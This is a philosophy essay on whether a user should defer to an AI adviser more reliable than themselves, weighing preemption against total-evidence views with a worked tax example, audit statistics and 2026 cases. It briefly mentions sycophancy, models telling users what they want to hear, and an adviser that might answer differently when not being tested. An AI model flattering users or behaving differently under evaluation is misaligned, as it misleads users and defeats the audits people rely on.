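# Deferring to a more reliable AI adviser: epistemic preemption, total evidence and the value of checking for oneself

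## The question, a running example and the basic terms

Epistemic deference is believing something because a better-placed source believes it or has reported it. A patient who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis defers, and so does a driver who follows a navigation system down an unfamiliar road. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far people should defer, and in particular about what they should do with the reasons they already had. AI has made this disagreement more pressing because, in some fields, AI systems now answer questions correctly far more often than the people who consult them, and those people often already have an opinion and some grounds for it.

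In the running example, a self-employed user regularly asks an AI adviser whether an expense is tax-deductible. Over a long run of these yes-or-no questions, the AI is right 95% of the time. The user, working alone, is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Today they disagree, so exactly one of them is right. The user has read the official guidance, thought about how it applies, and concluded that the expense is deductible. The AI's answer is no. The user knows both percentages, and knows that this could be one of the 5% of questions the AI gets wrong.

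Is it irrational for the user to give their own reasoning any weight against the AI's answer? And would working through the problem again tell the user anything? Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone might think that the user's original reasoning still counts for a little, yet expect the user to reach the same result if they went through the same guidance again. It is also possible to think that the user should set their reasoning aside when deciding what to believe, and still see a point in checking, because a check could turn up a fact that the AI never had, such as an invoice the user forgot to mention.

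### The basic terms

A user can give weight to their own reasons without overruling the AI. Those reasons might change only the user's *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Somebody who thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain, and somebody who is almost certain of rain might have 0.98. In the tax case, the AI's record alone might support a credence of 0.95 in its answer. The user could accept that answer but, because of their own reasons, hold it with a credence of 0.9.

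A source's *reliability* is the share of questions of a given kind that it answers correctly. A neighbour who predicts each morning whether it will rain, and is right on nine days out of ten, has a reliability of 90%. The AI's 95% is an average over all expense questions, including easy ones, and today's question may be harder than most.

The phrase "of a given kind" refers to a *domain*, the range of questions over which someone has measured or assumed the adviser's reliability. High reliability in one domain may be a poor guide to reliability in another. For example, The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that AI has become very good at diagnosis, while doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. A patient could sensibly defer to an AI about what is wrong and to a doctor about what to do.

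*Testimony* is what another person tells us, considered as a ground for belief. A visitor who asks a passer-by the way to the station and follows their directions is relying on testimony. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril distinguishes this from believing something simply because another person believes it. Relying on testimony requires trust in the speaker's sincerity as well as their accuracy, whereas relying on a thermometer requires trust only in its accuracy. An AI adviser is hard to classify because its output has the form of a speaker's assertions, but the user's grounds for trusting it may be more like the grounds for trusting an instrument.

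An *epistemic authority* is a source that is much better placed than you to find the truth on a given kind of question, and that you recognize as such. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) uses a fuller definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, which adds that the authority must be able and prepared to help you reach the truth. On both definitions, whether a source is an authority depends on the person. A family doctor is an authority on heart disease for most patients but probably not for a cardiologist. A quack whom a patient trusts is not an authority because he isn't better placed to find the truth, and an excellent doctor whom the patient takes for a quack is not one because the patient doesn't recognize her expertise.

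Whether an AI can be an authority in this sense depends on what authority requires. Some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and to be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. Others require only that it be better placed to supply reliable information. Lange argues that some AI systems already fill this role, and takes that as a reason to favour the second approach and reject accounts that require beliefs. In the tax case, the AI is more reliable than the user, and the user recognizes this, so it doesn't matter whether the AI believes anything.

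Philosophers call new information that takes away a person's justification for a belief a *defeater*. The last two terms name kinds of defeater. A *rebutting defeater* is evidence that the belief is false. Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, gives the example of a fan with tickets for tonight's concert who learns that a band member has fallen ill and the show is off. An *undercutting defeater* is evidence that the grounds for a belief do not support it, whether or not the belief is true. In Kelp's example, someone believes that a surface is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it, so that it would look red even if it were white. The surface may still be red, but its looking red no longer gives them any reason to think so.

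Both kinds of defeater can occur in the tax case. The AI's answer is a rebutting defeater for the user's belief, because it is evidence that the expense is not deductible. If the user noticed that the guidance they had read was for the wrong tax year, that would be an undercutting defeater, because the expense might still be deductible but their reading would no longer support that conclusion. The AI's answer can also be undercut, for example if the user mistyped the date of purchase when asking the question.

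Defeaters can also be misleading. Kelp imagines that somebody sent the cancellation notice by mistake and the concert is going ahead. He reports that most philosophers who write on defeat think the fan loses their justification anyway. Similarly, the user might be right about the expense when the AI makes one of its occasional errors, and could still be rational in giving up the correct answer. Whether the user is rational is therefore a separate question from who is right in this case.

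### Hardwig's layperson

The philosopher John Hardwig states the problem bluntly in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He starts by noting that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. Suppose one person, A, has good evidence for a claim, and another, B, has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Is it rational for B to believe the claim?

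Hardwig thinks B's belief is rational even in the hardest case, where B has not carried out the inquiry, could perhaps never become competent to do so, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. He argues that any complex culture has far more relevant evidence than one person could possess. If B's belief were irrational, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be too, and people would become less rational as their culture came to know more.

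Hardwig argues that nobody can avoid depending on experts in every subject, though he grants that a talented person could escape dependence on any given expert. B could therefore read up on this subject and stop depending on A, as Kant might suggest, since he made "think for oneself" one of his maxims for avoiding error. But a person who tried to do this in every subject would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred, so Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". On his view, a patient faced with conflicting medical opinions should not make their own diagnosis, even after reading a little about the illness. Laypeople may put objections to an expert, and some of those objections may be devastating, but he holds that only someone with the expert's training can judge which ones are. The layperson must therefore sometimes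 accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems good to them.

The "sometimes" allows for exceptions. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. When the best experts disagree and nobody can rank them, the layperson should suspend belief if possible. Someone who cannot find out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to them.

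The most contentious step in the argument is Hardwig's view that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. He holds that they show only that A knows what he is talking about, and that the case for the claim is no stronger after B hears of A. Many readers will want to object that, from B's standpoint, a reliable person's opinion does make the claim more probable. Hardwig anticipates this in a footnote and replies that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. The objection still matters, because if an expert's opinion is evidence, why should B not add it to B's other evidence?

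Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, describes the conflict between deferring and thinking for oneself as a tension between two things we value, epistemic autonomy and the love of truth. Anyone who takes an inquiry seriously should, it seems, take the best available route to the answer, which is typically to rely on somebody else.

### What a superhuman adviser changes

Hardwig was writing about human experts, whose colleagues could understand them and check their work. An AI adviser can now be more reliable than the experts too. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom looks for flaws in the diagnosis the others favour. The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网,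 the system's diagnoses were correct about 83% of the time, against about 36% for doctors who were free to look things up. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) specifies that these were general physicians, so specialists might have done better. The test also relied on simulations built from difficult past cases, which makes it a weak guide to routine clinical practice. Still, the doctors trailed the system by 47 percentage points, nearly twice the gap in the tax example. Hardwig's layperson could check on one expert by asking others, but that helps less when the others are much less reliable than the adviser they are vouching for.

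The reasoning may also be inaccessible to everyone. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, that he had found with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that he released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the organization behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the next day that the proof is correct. But no human has read it through. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

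Mathematics is a favourable case because a mechanical check can replace trust in the AI's record, whereas most questions that people put to an adviser have no such check. Not every AI proof is so opaque, either. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a related result by the time Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) was published. In the tax case, the AI could well explain its answer. But a user who cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one is in much the same position as Hardwig's layperson, who hears the expert's reasons and cannot assess them.

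Many people also consult the same AI. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 5 December 2026). An accountant with a mistaken idea about expenses misleads a few dozen clients, whereas a mistake built into ChatGPT could reach nearly everyone who asks it the same question. It also becomes harder to get an independent second opinion. If the user asks a friend about the expense, and the friend has asked the same AI, their agreement adds little or nothing to the AI's original answer.

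### Two rival answers

On the *preemption view*, which Zagzebski modelled on Joseph Raz's account of political authority, an authority's judgment replaces your own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. On the *total-evidence view*, which Jennifer Lackey and others defend, an authority's judgment is one piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, that you combine with your other evidence. The dispute continues. In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) asks whether experts' opinions bind us at all, and what duties towards them would remain if we rejected preemption.

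The two views can recommend the same answer to the tax question, but they differ over whether the quality of the user's own reasons should affect their final credence. The user might have reached their own conclusion by reading the rules carefully, or by relying on a half-remembered remark from a colleague. On the preemption view, the user should end up with the same credence in both cases, so long as the AI remains an authority for them. On the total-evidence view, the two credences may differ, though perhaps only by a hundredth.

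## Establishing that the AI is more reliable on the question at hand

Both views assume that the AI is an authority for the user. The tax example stipulates this with two percentages, 95 and 70. A real user has to find out whether it is true, and a general impression that the AI is very capable is not enough.

### More reliable than whom, and by what method

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defines an expert relative to a particular person. E is an expert relative to S in a domain if and only if E is more reliable than S at judging matters in that domain on the basis of a domain-specific method and relevant input. He includes the method because of cases like a comet's return. An astrophysicist can predict the return far more accurately than a layperson, but she is no better at seeing that the comet is there once it appears in the night sky.

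The same limit applies to the tax adviser. The AI may be much better than the user at applying the official guidance to a purchase the user has described, but it has no such advantage in judging how often the user drives the van on private trips. If the disagreement turns out to be about those trips, the AI's record with the guidance does not settle it.

Jäger's full definition of an epistemic authority, which Lange quotes, also ties authority to a particular time and goal, and requires the source to be in a substantially better position than the user. The time matters because an AI that was perfectly accurate about last year's tax rules may be out of date after a new budget. The goal matters because an adviser that works well for a user who only wants the right answer may be useless to someone who wants to understand the rule.

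"Substantially" excludes a narrow lead. Grundmann makes a similar point about two weak philosophy students, one with a C average and one with a D. The C student is not an expert, even relative to the D student, because an expert must also meet some absolute standard. On yes-or-no questions, an adviser that is right 55% of the time is more reliable than a user who is right 52% of the time, but it is only slightly better than chance.

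### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

On the standard account, an authority must have beliefs, because it must know or understand much more than a novice does, and that takes beliefs. If large language models have no beliefs, even an excellent track record could not make one an authority. The philosopher Rico Hauswald examined this argument in a 2025 article, which Mizrahi (2025) summarizes and then attacks in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. Hauswald noticed that people deal with language models much as a novice deals with a human authority. He saw three possible responses: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the standard account of authority. He chose the third. On his account, a user defers to a language model by treating its outputs as signs of what is true, strong enough for the user to believe what they suggest.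 The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's account counts too many things as authorities. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so on this account they would be an authority on it. Bell thinks this reduces authority to mere reliability. The objection is a good one if the aim is to define "authority". It matters less to someone deciding what to believe, who should still prefer a count of the rings to their own guess.

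One of Mizrahi's two objections is that language models may be "bullshit machines", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of producing statements without any concern for whether they are true. Hauswald's answer is plain from his title, *Why Shouldn’t There be Reliable “Bullshit Machines”?* A system could have no concern for the truth and still give answers that are usually true.

The other objection is that a language model cannot take responsibility for what it tells people. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) goes further and argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. The objection has some merit, because a client can demand an explanation, and perhaps compensation, from an accountant who gets a deduction wrong, which gives the accountant a reason to be careful. But if someone has already measured how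 often the AI is right, having a responsible person mainly gives the client someone to complain to, and it is unclear how much it adds to the probability that today's answer is correct.

Ferrario and colleagues (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that humans are obliged to rely on an AI simply because its predictions are highly accurate. In their view, expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. Their objection depends largely on whether an expert has to understand the subject, and Grundmann, in *Experts*, argues that understanding is not necessary. His example is the mathematician Ramanujan, who could see the correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs. Other people should clearly have deferred to him on mathematics because he was extremely reliable.

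Grundmann does not think that reliability is enough to make someone an expert, though. He imagines Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who answers whenever Max asks. Max's mathematical beliefs are almost always true, but he is still not an expert. Grundmann therefore requires an expert to have more evidence than most people, to reason from it better than they do, and to be sufficiently competent as a result.

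A language model might be roughly like a very well-connected Max on questions of tax, repeating what human experts have written. That is hard to maintain about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no earlier proof to repeat. Even so, a person with a question about mathematics and no better contact than Max would do well to ask him. A functional account, on which superior reliability is what counts, seems to be enough for the purposes of deference.

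Ferrario and colleagues also propose that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be an expert and an authority. This might help a third party decide whether to trust a doctor working with an AI, but it offers the doctor little guidance when they and the AI disagree.

A more recent exchange is about whether to compare AI with human experts at all. Eloïse Boisseau argued against the analogy in 2026. The abstract of an earlier talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, had already complained that people "unscrupulously" present artificial systems as making decisions and issuing diagnoses. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to establish that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They conclude that Boisseau's objections fail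 against this more modest claim, and add that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had found features of both in the AI systems that scientists use, and argued that the grounds for relying on them are philosophically new.

Whether we class an AI as an instrument or an expert matters in practice, because people decide whether to trust the two in different ways. They test a thermometer against known temperatures, but they judge a doctor by her training, her colleagues' opinion of her and any financial interest she may have. A user could try both methods on an AI, but they do not work equally well.

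### Goldman's novice

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) is the classic treatment of how to recognize an expert. Goldman traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman considers a novice faced with two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions on the subject or does not trust them, and so cannot use them to choose between the experts.

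Goldman thinks a layperson's trust in an expert need not be blind, although Hardwig had described it that way. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons to believe that they are good. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes, who hears a voice describing the make and colour of passing cars. It is reasonable to believe the voice until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The listener can discover this about the speaker without knowing anything about cars.

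The distinction helps with the tension that *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes between using evidence to identify an authority and believing the authority on its say-so. The tax user can check how the AI did on earlier questions without relying on their own view of today's expense. Their reasoning would be circular only if they rated the AI less reliable for disagreeing with them today.

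Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Bell suggests reasoning about an AI as if it were a human testifier, unless some difference between them affects the question. Bell thinks consensus, bias and track record also apply to AI. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, accepts that a language model can be a credible expert under limited conditions, but considers Goldman's criteria for expertise outdated for such systems.

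Arguments lose most of their value as evidence of reliability when the adviser is an AI. Goldman doubted that novices could assess an expert's premises, many of which are "esoteric", meaning that only specialists can judge whether they are true. He put more hope in how experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, this is some sign that the first has greater expertise, and quick, smooth replies may be a weaker sign. Grundmann doubts even this for humans, because a quack may perform as well as a competent expert or better. Such signs are weaker still with a language model, which can reply fluently and immediately whether or not the reply is correct. Users may also be impressed by the wrong thing, since *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links showing users a model's step-by-step reasoning to their seeing the model as superior and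 deferring to it.

*Agreement* among advisers must be used with care as a sign of reliability. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no support to his opinion. Grundmann holds that consensus indicates truth only if each of those who agree is sufficiently reliable and they judge independently. Two answers from the same AI are not independent. Asking two AIs from different companies is better, though the companies may have trained them on much of the same text, including the same mistakes.

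*Credentials* are evidence of an AI's reliability too, but they show less than they do for a person. A person who passes an accountancy exam has usually also learned to notice a missing invoice and to ask what a purchase was for, although the exam may test neither. Examiners rely on these abilities going together in people. When an AI passes the same exam, that is good evidence that it can answer similar questions, but much weaker evidence that it can do the rest of an accountant's work.

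*Interests and biases* are still worth looking for, though their sources differ from those in human experts. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work free of social and economic pressure. But their developers do face such pressure, and a developer that wants users to come back has some reason to build an agreeable product. Bell mentions sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, and counts unsuitable gaps in the training data as a counterpart of human bias. Because of sycophancy, if the tax user told the AI that they thought the expense was deductible, a "yes" would have been weak confirmation, and its "no" deserves to be taken more seriously.

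AI differs most from human experts in how easily its *track record* can be tested. Grundmann gives track records a marginal place because laypeople can seldom check what experts say. They can see whether a predicted comet arrives, but historians and philosophers make few such predictions, and laypeople often cannot follow laboratory results. He advises them to rely on science to select competent people, and then on agreement among those people. For an AI, the order of preference is nearly reversed, with track records first, because an AI can answer three thousand old tax questions in an afternoon, which no accountant would do for a prospective client.

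### How many answers to check

An audit starts with a set of past questions whose answers others have established. For the tax user, these might come from published rulings, preferably ones issued after the AI's training ended, so that it cannot have memorized them. The auditor puts the questions to the AI and counts its errors.

Suppose an audit of 300 questions finds no errors in the AI's answers. If the AI gets a share *p* of such questions wrong, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it answers *n* questions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 questions, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. An AI that was wrong 1% of the time would therefore make no mistakes in only about one such audit in twenty, and a worse AI would do so less often. Statisticians say that the error rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. This does not mean there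 is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely various error rates were before the audit.

A handy approximation is that *n* answers without an error put the error rate below 3/*n*, so the number of checks rises quickly with the standard:

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Checked answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | about 300 |
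| 0.1% or more | about 3,000 |

A single mistake in 300 answers raises the upper limit on the AI's error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. At the strictest standard, errors in the answer key also matter. If one in 200 entries is wrong, an AI that answers all 3,000 questions correctly will appear to get 15 wrong.

Showing only that the AI is more reliable than the user takes far less work, and the comparative part of Grundmann's definition requires no more than that. Questions on which both give the same answer can be left out, because they don't show which of the two is more reliable. If the AI was right in nine out of ten disagreements, two equally reliable judges would produce that result in the AI's favour only about 1% of the time. If the AI is right on 95% of questions and the user on 70%, they must disagree on between 25% and 35% of them, so 30 or 40 old questions should supply about ten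 disagreements. For the comparison to be valid, the user has to write down their own answers before looking at the AI's.

These figures assume that the test questions are a random sample of the kind the user will ask. Three hundred rewordings of one question about train fares are closer to a sample of one than a sample of three hundred. The audit should also use the version of the AI that the user will have, with the same settings and access to the same documents. It assumes, too, that the AI answers the same way when nobody is testing it, which a dishonest adviser might not do.

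### When the record is for a different kind of question

An AI's average reliability can overstate its reliability on a particular question. Suppose that four-fifths of expense questions are routine and the AI gets 99% of them right, while the rest are difficult and it gets 79% of those right. Its overall reliability is 95%, as in the example. If today's expense is one of the difficult ones, the relevant figure is 79%, which a user with long experience of their own trade might match.

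An audit may miss rare kinds of question altogether. Suppose the AI is wrong about every purchase made partly in a foreign currency, and one question in 500 concerns such a purchase. A random sample of 300 questions would contain none of them about 55% of the time. The auditor could report a perfect score even though the AI would give a wrong answer to any user who asked about such a purchase.

Probably the most common mistake is to judge an AI's reliability on one subject by its score on another. By September 2026 AI models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That score doesn't show that they can be trusted with the opening hours of a polling station. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots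 carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude.

Answering these questions correctly requires current local information, because the rules differ from place to place and change between elections. Skill at mathematical proofs is no substitute for that information. A voter who reads the election office's notice could easily be more reliable than a chatbot that has not seen it. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

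Lange advises against deferring to an AI on questions outside the domain in which someone has validated it. This is sound, but any question belongs to many domains at once. The tax user might be asking about a second-hand desk bought for a home office in the first year of business. Audited questions that closely resemble this question are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. If only 12 of the 300 audited questions were about home offices, 12 correct answers would rule out only error rates above about 22%, compared with 1% for the whole set. That is enough to favour the AI over a user who gets 30% of home-office questions wrong, but not over one who gets 10% wrong. The user can account for the remaining doubt about the AI's superiority later, when deciding how much weight to give its answer.

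## The case for setting one's own reasons aside

Defenders of the preemption view say that when a user has good grounds for thinking the AI more reliable than they are on a question, they should leave out the reasons they already had when deciding what to believe. The idea comes from political philosophy, where Joseph Raz used it to explain what people do when they accept an authority.

### From obedience to belief

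Raz gives the example of two people who cannot settle a dispute and agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The arbitrator considers the reasons on each side, and after the decision neither party may reopen the matter by citing the same reasons. Someone who complies only when they think the arbitrator got it right has not accepted the arbitrator's authority.

Raz described authority in a set of theses, and Zagzebski adapted the four below to belief. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren agrees with her about preemption but disputes other parts of the adaptation.

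| Thesis | Raz, on directives | Zagzebski, on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Content independence | An authority's directive is a reason to act, whatever it tells people to do. | An authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, whatever the belief happens to be. |
| Preemption | The directive replaces people's own reasons about what to do. | The authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the question. |
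| Dependence | The authority should base directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. | The authority should form the belief in a way that the person, on careful reflection, thinks worth imitating. |
| Justification | Someone normally has authority over people who will act better on the reasons that apply to them by following the directives than by relying on their own judgment. | A person may believe on authority if they judge, as carefully as they can, that this is more likely to get them to the truth than working it out themselves. |

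In the tax case, content independence means that the AI's "no" gives the user a reason to believe "no", and a "yes" would have given them an equally good reason to believe "yes". Zagzebski also has a second justification thesis, which concerns whether a belief would survive the person's own careful reflection. The track record argument below is about truth, so it supports only the version in the table.

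A preempted reason stays in a person's mind. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey reports Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may still be in a hurry and may still worry about a fine, but does not weigh either against the law. Grundmann likewise holds that preempted reasons remain and can go on influencing how things seem to the person. His example is a rope tied tightly around the equator and then lengthened by 12 metres. The rope would stand about 1.9 metres above the ground (12 divided by 2π), though most people feel sure that it would still lie almost on the ground. Someone who accepts the answer on a mathematician's word may still feel that it must be wrong. On the preemption view, they can have that feeling, and even explain where it comes from, as long as they don't use it as a reason.

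Keren points out that an epistemic authority cannot create reasons the way a government can. A government that orders everyone to drive on the left creates a reason to do so that nobody had before. The AI's answer, by contrast, does not make an expense non-deductible, and if the AI had no good grounds for its "no", the reason it gave the user was misleading. Keren therefore describes epistemic authority as a power to pass on good reasons that already exist.

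He also argues for preemption from what people may reasonably complain about. If a speaker says "trust me" and the listener believes them without considering any other evidence, the speaker can hardly object afterwards that the listener should have weighed everything. A speaker who had only presented some good evidence could make that objection. Similarly, parents who hide cameras around the house just in case do not really trust the babysitter. These examples help explain what trusting someone involves, but they don't settle whether the user should trust the AI that far.

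### The track record argument

Raz argues for setting one's own reasons aside with the example of an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. All the investor knows about a certain financial expert is that she makes the right decision more often than they do. If the investor makes up their own mind first and then gives the expert's opinion some extra weight, that weight will reverse their decision only some of the time. Raz argues that the investor will do as well as the expert only in the cases where they end up following her, so their best policy is to follow her every time.

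The tax example provides numbers for testing this. The table shows 1,000 questions on which the AI is right 95% of the time and the user 70%. It assumes that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true answer, an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User right** | 665 | 35 |
| **User wrong** | 285 | 15 |

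The AI and the user disagree on 320 of the 1,000 questions. A user who always follows the AI gets 950 right. A user who overrules it in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, loses about 71 correct answers and gains about 9, and so gets 88.75% right. The 88.75% figure holds even if the errors are not independent. If the AI is right with frequency *a*, the user alone is right with frequency *u*, and the user overrules the AI in a random fraction *f* of their disagreements, the user will be right with frequency *a* − *f*(*a* − *u*). Random overruling therefore lowers the user's score whenever the AI is more accurate than the user.

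Raz understates how often someone who contradicts the authority is wrong. He says that when he still contradicts the authority, his rate of mistakes stays as it was. The user is normally wrong 30% of the time, but is wrong in 89% of disagreements with the AI, because the AI disagrees mostly on questions the user has got wrong.

Zagzebski also cites psychology experiments in which subjects predict whether the next light will be red or green, when green has come up 75% of the time. Humans tend to predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. Raz and Zagzebski conclude that a person who has identified an expert should follow the expert's advice every time.

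Subjects in the light experiments have no information specific to the next flash, so anyone who departs from green is guessing. The tax user, by contrast, has read the guidance and has some idea of how clear it was. The experiments show how much accuracy people lose when they overrule a good source for no reason, as they apparently tend to do, but they don't test what happens when people have a reason to overrule it.

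### Following every time without setting reasons aside

Lackey, who thinks people should always treat experts as advisers, has three objections to the track record argument.

One objection is that Raz and Zagzebski do not follow their own rule. They tell people to always follow an authority, yet they also allow a person to stop treating someone as an authority if they say something outrageous. Lackey argues that a person has to compare an answer with what they already believe to notice that it is outrageous, which sounds very much like weighing. If she is right, the rule is to follow the authority except when there is strong evidence against doing so. That rule would still cover nearly all of the AI's answers to tax questions.

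Her most important objection is that a person could follow an authority every time without preemption. A user might keep weighing their own reasons and find that the AI's answer always outweighs them. The argument is about how often each policy leads to the right answer, so this user would score 95%, just like one who had set their reasons aside and reached the same answers.

Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, replies that nobody is entitled to give an authority whatever weight would guarantee agreement with it. The weight should match how trustworthy the authority is, and then the person's own view will sometimes prevail. In his example, an authority leans slightly towards a claim, with a credence of 0.55, while a layperson strongly disbelieves it, with a credence of 0.1. The layperson considers the authority twice as trustworthy as themselves and so gives the authority's opinion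 a weight of two-thirds. The weighted average is 0.4, so the layperson ends up disbelieving a claim that the authority leans towards.

His example works because the authority is so hesitant. With the same weights, an authority whose credence is above 0.75 would prevail over any layperson, however sure the layperson was, since two-thirds of 0.75 is 0.5. The tax AI is right in 89% of its disagreements with the user. A user who knows only the two records, and weights them honestly, will side with the AI in every disagreement without any special adjustment. On questions like these, Lackey's objection succeeds. The track record argument shows that the user should accept the AI's answers, but not that they must ignore their own reasons. A user whose reasons are much stronger on some questions than on others might sometimes have reasons that outweigh the AI's answer. Lackey's remaining objection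 concerns whether that would help or hurt.

### Overruling only when certain

Lackey suggests that a person could do better than always following the authority by following it except when they know it is wrong, are certain it is wrong, or find what it says highly doubtful.

The AI is wrong and the user right on 35 questions in every 1,000, so a user who overruled the AI on exactly those could in principle score 98.5%. Suppose the user feels certain in 20 of the 320 disagreements and overrules the AI only in those. If the user is right in 15 of the 20, their score rises from 95% to 96%. If they are right in only 5, it falls to 94%. To improve their score, they must be right in more than half of the cases where they feel certain, which is hard because they are right in only 11% of disagreements overall. They would have to be more than eight times as likely to feel certain in a disagreement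 where they are right as in one where they are wrong (285 divided by 35).

Grundmann doubts that laypeople's certainty is nearly that informative. He relies on the psychologist David Dunning, who found that people feel confident in an answer when they have explicit reasons for it, when it comes to mind easily and when it fits what they already think. Somebody who knows little about a subject can meet all three conditions and still be wrong. They may not know which reasons matter, the answer may come easily because they have heard it often, and their existing views may be mistaken.

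The Monty Hall puzzle, which he uses in a related argument about conspiracy theories, illustrates this. A contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host then opens one of the other two, revealing no car, and offers a switch to the remaining door. In studies, about 85% of people keep their first choice because the two doors seem equally likely, but switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. Many of these people would no doubt be certain that a mathematician who told them to switch was wrong.

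Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, adds that the version about knowledge is of little practical use. A layperson can seldom know that an expert is wrong about their own subject, and learning the expert's opinion will usually undermine the layperson's claim to know. A layperson can also be sure of something without being likely to be right about it, and Hexsel suggests that a layperson's confidence often results from ignorance.

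Grundmann concedes that this is an empirical question, and an individual user could investigate it. Someone who writes down their answers to old tax questions before seeing the AI's could also record how sure they are of each one, then count how often they were right when they were certain and the AI disagreed. Until they have done so, the track record argument gives them good reason not to trust their certainty. But it cannot rule out every exception in advance, because whether exceptions help depends on the person and the kind of question.

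### The option of not deciding

Keren accepts that people should often believe on authority, but he thinks the track record argument doesn't show this. Raz's investor has two options, to sell or not to sell, and putting off the decision has the same result as not selling. A person deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If they suspend judgment whenever they and the expert disagree, they will make fewer mistakes than the expert.

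The tax figures support Keren's point. A user who believes an answer only when the AI agrees with them will hold 15 false beliefs per 1,000 questions, compared with 50 for a user who always follows the AI. But the cautious user also misses out on 285 true beliefs to avoid 35 false ones, which is sensible only for someone who thinks a false belief is more than eight times as bad as a true belief is good. If the adviser were right only 75% of the time, the user would give up 225 true beliefs to avoid 175 false ones, and many people would find that attractive. Keren's point therefore matters much more for a mediocre adviser than for a very good one. It also matters less when the user has to act, because on the day the tax return is due they must either claim the expense or leave it out.

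He also objects to Zagzebski's justification thesis. Suppose Al knows he is very likely to get a certain question wrong if he works on it himself, and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to, though still very likely. Deferring to Sue is the best Al can do, so under the thesis he may believe what she believes. But if someone asks Al how he knows the answer, he can't reply that his other methods are even worse.

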